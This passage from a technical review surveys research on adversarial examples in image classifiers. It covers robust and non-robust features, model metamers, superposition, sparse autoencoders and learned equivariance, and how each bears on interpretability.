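2. Perturb the image slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

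The researchers chose the targets at random in one version. In the other, the target was always the next class on a fixed list, so everything a person could see in the images pointed to the wrong answer. Restricted ImageNet groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad kinds of animal.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
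| Relabelled, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the tiny perturbations must contain information that helps to classify real photographs. The next-class result of 43.7% is lower than the random-target result but more convincing. With random targets, a perturbation might add faint traces of the target's visible features, and the new network could learn from those. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which relies on robust features, random targets still gave 25.2% accuracy but next-class targets gave only 5.8%, so faint visible traces can't explain the 43.7%.

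Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing non-robust features from the data. For each CIFAR-10 image, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded almost as it did to the original. They then trained an ordinary network on the adjusted pictures. Under attacks with an ℓ2 norm of 0.25, this network was 48% accurate, compared with 4% for a network trained on the original images and 82% for an adversarially trained one. This favours the shared-feature reading, because the training method was ordinary and only the data had changed. But they did not test whether people found the new network easier to interpret.

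Some adversarial examples don't depend on useful features at all. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others, and networks trained on them learn almost nothing about real images. Casper points out that an attacker has to aim for this result deliberately, which suggests that ordinary attacks mostly do exploit useful features. (Casper also considers superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, as another possible cause of adversarial examples.)

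Non-robust features aren't defined by whether people can understand them, so the claim that people can't is a separate one. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment that complicates this claim. People were given a choice of labels and guessed which one a computer would assign to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they guessed correctly at rates well above chance. Choosing from a list is much easier than describing a feature, but people can evidently see some of what misleads a network.

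### Clearer gradients

People often explain a classification by displaying the network's gradient as a picture that highlights the most influential pixels. The picture tends to look like noise for ordinary networks and to follow the object for robust ones.

Ilyas and colleagues offer a mathematical reason, using two clouds of points with averages at μ and −μ. If the coordinates vary independently, the best ordinary classifier weights each coordinate by its value in μ divided by its variance, so its gradient favours coordinates that vary little. They show that adversarial training acts as though each variance s had grown to

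½s + c + √(cs + ¼s²)

where c depends on the strength of the attack. Suppose μ is (1, 0.2) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The second coordinate separates the classes better, because 0.2 is two standard deviations and 1 is only one, but it takes a much smaller perturbation to reverse. With c = 1, their formula gives these results:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | (1, 20) | (1, 0.47) |
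| Angle between the gradient and μ | 76° | 14° |
| Distance from a class average to the boundary | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy without an attack | 98.7% | 86.3% |

Following the robust classifier's gradient moves a point almost straight towards the average of the other class, so the point begins to resemble a typical member of that class. Following the ordinary classifier's gradient changes almost nothing but the second coordinate. The robust classifier is therefore easier to understand, but only because it makes little use of the more informative coordinate.

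The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement for every μ, because it compares the two classifiers each at the μ where its alignment is worst. Also, a direction that leads towards the average of another class may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

### Inverting and editing a robust network

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered one photograph until it produced nearly the same activations in a network's last hidden layer as a second photograph. The altered photograph still looked like the original when the network was an ordinary one, but it came to look like the second photograph when the network was adversarially trained, even if the second showed a kind of object absent from the training data. The match also required a far larger change than any perturbation used in training, so adversarial training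 had affected the network's behaviour well outside the small regions around its training images.

They then altered images to maximise the activation of a single unit in that layer. This mostly produced meaningless patterns with an ordinary network but recognisable features with a robust one, where a given unit produced the same feature whatever the starting image. By stopping early, they could add a feature, such as stripes or red limbs, while leaving the rest of the photograph recognisable.

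These results are striking, but the researchers judged them by eye. Gaziv and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that perturbations designed with robust networks also change what people see, so robust networks share some features with human vision. To find out how much they share, researchers also have to look at which changes to an image don't affect the networks.

### Model metamers

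A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces the same activations in a model as a natural one. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, make one by recording a network's activations a at some layer for a photograph, then starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels to reduce

‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖

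where a′ is the activations for the adjusted image. The network's weights stay fixed. Once the activations match at one layer, they match at every later layer too, so the network classifies the metamer as it does the photograph. Earlier layers can still respond differently.

If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise the metamer as the same kind of object as the original. Feather and colleagues chose this weaker requirement, rather than requiring that people be unable to tell the two images apart, because networks learn a single task, while people can use everything they see to spot a difference. Metamers that people can't recognise usually don't look like any particular object, unlike invariance-based adversarial examples.

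In each of two experiments, about twenty people sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The metamers came from ten image networks, including the two that then ranked highest at predicting brain responses. People recognised metamers from the early layers fairly well, but their accuracy fell with depth and was close to chance at the last layers. The networks recognised these metamers as easily as real photographs. People also struggled with late-layer metamers from networks trained on larger datasets or without labels, and from two networks that recognise spoken words.

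Feather and colleagues then tried changing the networks. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which extends their method to networks that process graphs, summarises these experiments and reports that adversarial training did the most to make metamers recognisable. But in every network, people still recognised late-layer metamers much less often than natural images. Some changes made metamers more recognisable without making the network more robust, so the two qualities are at least partly separate.

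### How the search affects the verdict

Engstrom and colleagues' results make robust networks look close to human vision, while Feather and colleagues' results still show a large gap. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, argue that studies in this area often disagree because they generate the matching images differently. A network has a vast number of matching images for each photograph, and the method of search determines which one turns up. Write g for the network's activations at the chosen layer. Their search minimises

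‖g(target) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(target)‖ + λR(x)

where R expresses a preference among images. They compared three choices. With R set to zero, the search has no preference. A second version of R penalises fine detail, as many earlier researchers had done to get better-looking pictures. A third rewards images that look unlike the target.

The table shows how often the finished image was closer to the target than to the noise the search started from, according to LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual similarity.

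| Network | No preference | Prefers smooth images | Prefers images unlike the target | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ordinary | 0% | 21% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 63% | 79% | 0% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16, adversarially trained | 0% | 41% | 1% | 48% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ordinary | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 51% | 46% | 14% | 39% |

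The two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are almost equally robust, yet without a preference in the search, VGG16 scores close to zero and ResNet-18 scores 63%. The same difference appeared when people judged whether the finished image looked more like the target or the starting noise. They chose the target 96% of the time for ResNet-18 and 39% for VGG16. Robustness to small perturbations is therefore not enough to give a network human-like invariances. This counts against the simplest form of the shared-feature reading, in which removing non-robust features should make any network easier for people to understand.

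LPIPS is better at ranking networks than at measuring how good they are. For the robust ImageNet ResNet-50, people chose the target 99.5% of the time, about twice as often as LPIPS did. They also matched the network's images to the correct photograph out of three similar ones 97% of the time. This is much better than one would expect from Feather and colleagues' study, probably because comparing an image with the original is easier than naming what it shows.

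The scores for the third search need more caution because the search worked directly against LPIPS. They suggest that even robust networks ignore differences people would find obvious, but the search may have found images that LPIPS rates as different from the target even though they look like it to a person. Nanda and colleagues surveyed people only about images from the search without a preference.

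They also found that adversarial training made a network's invariances more human-like, as did architectures with residual connections and a loss that teaches a network, without labels, to recognise altered copies of the same image. Stronger augmentation with flips, colour changes and blur did not help ordinarily trained classifiers. Teaching a classifier to ignore a few chosen transformations apparently doesn't give it human-like invariances in general.

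### Quirks of individual networks

Feather and colleagues found that if other networks recognised a model's metamers, people usually did too. This suggests that many unrecognisable metamers come from invariances specific to one network. If so, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise, because the networks don't share those invariances.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by adjusting each image against several networks in rotation, a few steps at a time. Combining four convolutional networks gave recognisable metamers even from late layers, whereas single networks did not. Other networks classified these late-layer images correctly about 42% of the time, compared with less than 20% in most of the team's earlier attempts. Robust convolutional networks also worked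 well when combined. A set of robust transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise, so a realistic picture isn't proof that a network has kept the information that identifies the object. The researchers tested recognition with other networks, not people, so the result supports the explanation only indirectly.

Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (November 2026) found similar differences between families of architectures. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, they used 80 image networks from 15 families to predict activity in two visual areas of the brain. They made 9,000 metamers, each designed to keep one family's predictions unchanged. On a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated images, the metamers changed their own family's predictions by 0.09 on average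 and other families' predictions by 0.41. Some gap was inevitable because they optimised each image for its own family. Even so, networks that predict the same brain data can ignore quite different things in an image. The study did not ask people to identify the images.

### Are more human-like networks harder to attack?

If robustness and human-like vision go together, networks that see more like people should also resist attacks better. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested this in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* by comparing 118 networks' accuracy under AutoAttack with their scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests that measure how closely a network resembles biological vision. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

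| Kind of benchmark, averaged | Most variation in robustness it explained |
|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 13% |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 7% |
| Performance on vision tasks, such as distorted images | 27% |

These relationships are weak, and the one for human behaviour was statistically significant only for the smallest attack. Against the two larger attacks, many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness.

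A few benchmarks predicted robustness much better. Two compare a network's responses to textures with recordings from early visual areas of the brain. Others use images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and measure how often the network classifies them by shape. Hoak and colleagues describe the best predictors as tests of texture preference, which is confusing because the conflict tests give higher scores for using shape. Their results suggest that networks that rely on shape tend to be harder to attack. But with so many benchmarks, a few could correlate strongly with robustness by chance, and differences in the networks' architecture and training could also explain the correlations.

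Hoak and colleagues had to exclude seven networks whose first layers imitate the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run on them. Earlier work had reported that such networks were more robust, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that it overestimated the networks' robustness because the design disrupts gradients.

### Faithful explanations

An explanation can be clear but wrong about the model. Engstrom and colleagues criticize the usual methods for picturing what a unit in an ordinary network responds to on these grounds. These methods add a preference for natural-looking images, which makes it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network. Ilyas and colleagues go further and argue that while a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

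Nanda and colleagues' figures show that the first worry is justified. For the ordinary ResNet-18, adding a preference for smooth images raised the score from 0% to 21% without any change to the network. For the robust ResNet-50, the score was about the same with or without it. Pictures made from a robust network therefore seem to depend less on help from the method, which is an advantage.

This doesn't yet show that explanations of robust networks are faithful. A picture that strongly activates a unit shows one thing the unit responds to, but many other images might activate it just as strongly. The picture also doesn't show how the network combines that unit with others to classify an ordinary photograph. Engstrom and colleagues add stripes to an image by changing it to increase the activation of a "stripes" unit, so the unit is bound to respond. A better test would be to predict from the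 picture how the network will classify new photographs of striped and plain objects, then check the predictions.

Even a faithful explanation of a robust network explains only that network. In Nanda and colleagues' tests, the robust ResNet-50 classified 63% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary one. A developer who uses the ordinary network for its accuracy can't rely on pictures from the robust one to understand it, because the two may differ in the features that people can't interpret. Casper therefore expects that people may never fully understand a non-robust vision network through intuitive concepts, though other kinds of explanation might work.

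## Overlapping and symmetric features inside networks

Casper suspects that the features an attacker can reverse are also the ones people can't understand. Superposition offers a different explanation for why fragile networks tend to be hard to interpret. It is about how a network stores its features, so it could make a network fragile and hard to interpret even if every feature made sense to people.

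A layer with 100 units can store up to 100 features in directions at right angles to each other, so that changing one feature doesn't affect the reading of another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than this by letting their directions overlap. They do this when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Many features in language models seem very sparse. For example, a model may store information about a person whose name makes up less than one in a million pieces of its training text.

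Overlapping features make a network harder to interpret. One unit may respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher can't list the network's features by going through its units one at a time.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. The inner product of any two arrows is −½. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the network's reading of the first one is

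a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃

If only the second feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are −½, 1 and −½. A ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into the correct values, 0, 1 and 0. Errors appear only when features occur together. For example, if the first two are both present with strength 1, each reads as ½. But if each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, features occur together in only about 0.03% of inputs, so the network has gained a third feature with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary data.

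An attacker can create combinations that ordinary data almost never contain. Suppose the attacker can change every strength by a small amount δ. Raising a₁ and lowering the other two shifts the first reading by

δ + ½δ + ½δ = 2δ

Without overlap, the shift would be only δ. If the limit applies to the combined length of the three changes, the shift is 1.22 times as large as without overlap. More generally, for M features spread evenly over m dimensions, this ratio is √(M/m), so it would be 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions. Most of the changes are to features unrelated to the target, which might be why adversarial perturbations look like noise.

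### Whether overlap causes adversarial examples

Elhage and colleagues' toy network takes a list of feature strengths x, compresses it into a smaller layer, and tries to rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction that stores one feature, and a negative bias b filters out small amounts of interference. "Toy Models of Superposition" found that superposition can make this network vulnerable to attack, and predicted that robust networks would store fewer features, perform worse and be easier to interpret. In a brief test, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required perturbations 80% as long as the input vector.

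In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (August 2025), Gorton and Lewis tested whether changing superposition changes robustness, and the reverse. They trained 30 toy networks, each with 100 possible features and 20 dimensions, on data of different sparsity to vary superposition. They measured superposition as the number of features stored per dimension, which is 1.5 in the three-arrow example. Sparser data led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attacks a tenth as long as the average input. When they trained the networks adversarially, superposition fell at a given level of sparsity. In the pair they examined closely, features interfered about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

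The amount of superposition only partly explains a network's vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable than others.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first posted in October 2025, studied these arrangements directly. Their toy classifier receives several pieces of evidence for each class and has to pick the class with the largest total, after compressing everything into a few dimensions. In a linear network of this kind, the best perturbation for moving an input from class s to class t is

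δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where Wₑ maps the input into the small layer, and w_s and w_t are the directions that the network reads as evidence for the two classes. An attacker should therefore alter the evidence for any class whose direction overlaps with w_t − w_s, however irrelevant that class seems.

PGD found almost exactly this perturbation. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for random ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The match is largely expected, because PGD follows the gradient, and the formula for this perturbation also gives the gradient of a linear network's score difference.

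A better test removed the overlap by giving the layer as many dimensions as there were classes. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the network's answer without changing which class had the most evidence, and a network with enough dimensions can total the evidence for each class correctly. The experiment shows that overlap is enough to cause adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that it is necessary, and real networks can fail in many other ways.

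Overlap may also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Separately trained networks arranged features differently when the features were uncorrelated in the training data, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then added a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers. In one case, an attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also raised its score for "ship" and lowered its score for "horse", as the overlaps between class directions predicted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects like these was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. These correlations show that overlap shapes an attack's side effects, but not that it makes the attack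 succeed. The two-dimensional layer is also unrealistic, since it cut accuracy on clean images from 89% to 59%.

Networks without a narrow layer can behave similarly. Increasing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. This counts somewhat against Casper's other suggestion, that robustness and interpretability are both side effects of regularisation, because this form of regularisation appears to increase overlap.

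### Whether adversarial training reduces overlap

Nobody knows all the features in a real network, so researchers have to measure superposition indirectly, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations by adding together a few directions from a long learned list. Ideally, each direction on the list corresponds to one feature.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet networks, described as ResNet18s. Other researchers had adversarially trained these networks against attacks of different sizes. The more robust the network, the more accurately an autoencoder could rebuild its activations with a given number of directions. They infer that robust networks have less superposition, and say they can't think of another explanation. But a robust network might discard fine detail, so its activations would vary in fewer ways and be easier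 to rebuild whether or not its features overlap.

They also counted the active directions. In the last stage of the network, a PGD attack raised the average from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attackers push many features at once. An FGSM attack raised it only to 128, though FGSM also fools ordinary networks. They couldn't run the reverse experiment, reducing superposition in a real network to see if it becomes more robust, because they had no way to change superposition directly.

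Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, published in December 2025, came to a more complicated conclusion. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a layer spreads its activity over the features found. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity, the number of "effective features" is

F = e^H, where H = −(the sum over i of pᵢ log pᵢ)

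Four features with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives the measure of superposition. In toy networks, where the true amount of superposition could be checked, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

They then trained networks against PGD attacks of increasing strength and compared F with its value under ordinary training.

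| Network and task | Largest reported change in effective features |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes of digits or clothes | Doubled |
| Small networks, ten classes of digits or clothes | Fell by 60% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Fell by 50% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | Rose fourfold |

Whether the number of features rises or falls seems to depend on how hard the task is relative to the network's capacity. Very small networks lost features on every task, while wide ones gained them even with ten classes. When Bereska and colleagues cut the ResNet to a quarter of its width, its deep layers no longer gained features. They suggest that a network adds features that help it resist attacks if it has spare capacity, and otherwise has to discard some.

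These results rule out the simple prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but they don't necessarily show that overlap is harmless. If a layer has 100 units and goes from 40 effective features to 80, the features can still all be at right angles to each other. An increase counts against the hypothesis only if the layer ends up with more features than units. The measure also depends on the autoencoder's settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons.

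The two ResNet results may be compatible. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so by Bereska and colleagues' account, a network trained on it has less spare capacity and should discard features. But the two teams also used different measures, and the layer widths Gorton and Lewis report are those of ResNet-50, a larger design. Applying both measures to the same networks would show whether the results conflict.

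### Fragile features or fragile storage

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi proposed that when superposition falls, it does so because adversarial training makes the network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer to store. To test this, Elimadi used Gorton and Lewis's toy network with 30 strong features, which the data generator multiplied by 6, and 70 faint ones, which it multiplied by 0.2. At all four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 faint features. At the two highest levels, an ordinary network dropped none.

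The match is perfect, but the design made it likely. With these settings, an attack has a length of about 1, while a faint feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker can easily overwhelm it. Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features are more interesting than these because they can predict the label very well. The four levels of sparsity also made a match more likely, because Elimadi chose them from the range in which adversarial training consistently made the network drop more features. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it does or why F rises in wide networks.

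Elimadi presents this as completing Gorton and Lewis's account, but it also suggests a different cause of fragility. Gorton and Lewis attribute fragility to overlap itself, whereas in Elimadi's explanation certain features are fragile, and removing them also reduces overlap. Stevinson and colleagues are closer to Gorton and Lewis, arguing that the same feature can be robust or brittle depending on how its direction relates to the decision boundary.

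Both views can explain why networks learned from Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images, so that result doesn't decide between them. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack works by activating combinations of useful features that interfere with the target, so another network could learn from those features.

Testing a network with enough room for every feature would help distinguish the two views. Such a network should be much harder to attack if the vulnerability comes from how features are stored, but it should still rely on faint patterns that an attacker can reverse if the vulnerability comes from the features themselves. Stevinson and colleagues' toy classifier had enough room and resisted every attack, but its data contained no such patterns.

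### Families of rotated and mirrored features

Symmetry could also make a network easier to understand by reducing the number of features that need separate explanations. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet whose only built-in symmetry is to shifts. They found that many of its units are transformed copies of one another. One family consists of ten curve detectors, each tuned to a different orientation, which respond in turn as a curve rotates. Other families detect circles of different sizes or the same contrast in different colours. Mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, are common in the middle layers.

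The connections between units follow the same pattern. Each later curve detector receives positive weights from earlier detectors with the same orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. Four early detectors and four later ones have 16 sets of weights between them, but if the weights depend only on the angle between the two curves, a researcher has to understand only four. Olah and colleagues compare this repetition to finding the same function copied throughout a computer program, where understanding one copy is enough. Some later units combine a whole family of detectors. For example, one unit responds to dog heads facing either way because it adds the outputs of the left-facing and right-facing detectors.

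Convolution already builds in symmetry across positions. Without it, each feature would need tens of thousands of shifted copies, and researchers would have to recognise them as copies. Olah and colleagues hope that building in more symmetries might make the early layers of vision networks another ten times simpler to understand. Families of symmetric features that arise without being built in are less convenient, because someone has to find them by hand, some have missing members, and a unit may differ from the others in its family in a small way that matters.

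*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) measured learned equivariance across networks instead of inspecting individual units. Data augmentation, convolutional designs and lower capacity all made the features more equivariant, so developers can encourage equivariance without building it in. However, the finding concerns only how regular the features are, and regular features can still be hard to interpret.

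Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. It learned many of the same families as InceptionV1, including curve, boundary and fur detectors, which supports their interpretation of the original network. But they did not try to tune the new network, and its accuracy was very low, so it is a poor guide to what a competitive equivariant network would learn.

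### Sparse autoencoders that allow for symmetry

Symmetry causes a problem for ordinary sparse autoencoders. Suppose a network represents an L-shape with a different direction for each of its four orientations. The autoencoder then needs four directions for what a person would call one feature. If it has too few directions, it may learn mixtures that help rebuild the activations but don't match any real feature. If it has more, many of them overlap and are harder to interpret.

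Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, published a solution in November 2025 that separates what is in the image from how someone has turned it. Write ψ(x) for the network's activations on an image x in a standard orientation, and ψ(gx) for those on a rotated copy. The method has two parts:

1. Train an autoencoder to produce the same features for every rotated copy. In one of the three versions they tried, it receives ψ(gx) but has to rebuild ψ(x).
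2. Learn a matrix M that predicts the effect of a quarter turn on the activations, so that Mψ(x) ≈ ψ(gx). Applying M twice should predict a half turn.

The second part works only if rotating the image changes the activations in a roughly linear way, which it did in these tests. For a small convolutional network, the linear map M explained 99% of the variation in the rotated activations, compared with 18% for assuming that rotation changed nothing. For a vision transformer, the figures were 98% and 95%. The second figure was high because rotation changed the transformer's activations much less.

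In a toy setting with up to 32 known features in 16 dimensions, the equivariant autoencoders recovered the true features better than standard ones when there were more features than dimensions. Nobody knows the true features of real networks, so Erdogan and Lucic trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to answer questions using the features the autoencoder had found. Each image contained four shapes, one in each quarter. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three networks, for probes that could use only 4 or 16 features. An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.

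| Question | Standard, 4 features | Equivariant, 4 features | Standard, 16 features | Equivariant, 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this shape present? | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| In this orientation? | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| In this position? | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| In this orientation and position? | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The gains are largest for orientation, but that comparison may not be fair. The equivariant method needs the image's angle of rotation to set how many times to apply M, and that angle helps to answer questions about orientation. The gain of five to seven points in the first row is better evidence, because rotation doesn't change whether a shape is present. In one exception, after the researchers added mirror images, a standard autoencoder with four times as many features did best on one set of position questions, at 0.64 against 0.60.

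Probes on photographs of galaxies and blood cells also worked better with the equivariant autoencoders. These probes used only the rotation-invariant features, so they gained no advantage from information about the rotation. On galaxies, they eventually matched probes that used the network's full activations.

Yet the equivariant autoencoders usually rebuilt the activations less accurately on both sets of photographs. Erdogan and Lucic conclude that, at least when the data have symmetries, how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds activations is a poor guide to how useful its features are. This is a reason for caution about Gorton and Lewis's ResNet result, which relies on rebuilding error. That result could still hold, because Gorton and Lewis compared different networks using the same kind of autoencoder, while Erdogan and Lucic compared different autoencoders on the same network.

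### Whether imposed invariance makes features cleaner

None of these experiments shows that making a network invariant gives it cleaner features. The superposition experiments varied the sparsity of the data, the width of a layer or whether adversarial training was used, but not the network's symmetries. Erdogan and Lucic built invariance into the tool they used to study the network, not the network itself. Olah and colleagues did impose symmetry on a network, but didn't measure whether people found its features easier to understand than InceptionV1's.

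The idea still has some indirect support. If a network's activations don't change when an image rotates, a standard autoencoder needs only one direction for each feature, and the problem that Erdogan and Lucic set out to solve doesn't arise. Consistent with this, their method helped more on the convolutional network, whose activations changed a lot under rotation, than on the vision transformer. An equivariant network's internal activations do change under rotation, but its designer knows in advance which units are copies of each other, so nobody has to search for the families.

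A direct test would be to train an ordinary network and an equivariant one to the same accuracy, then ask people to identify the features in each. The equivariant network would probably need fewer explanations, but seeing a confusing feature in sixteen orientations is unlikely to make it easier to understand.
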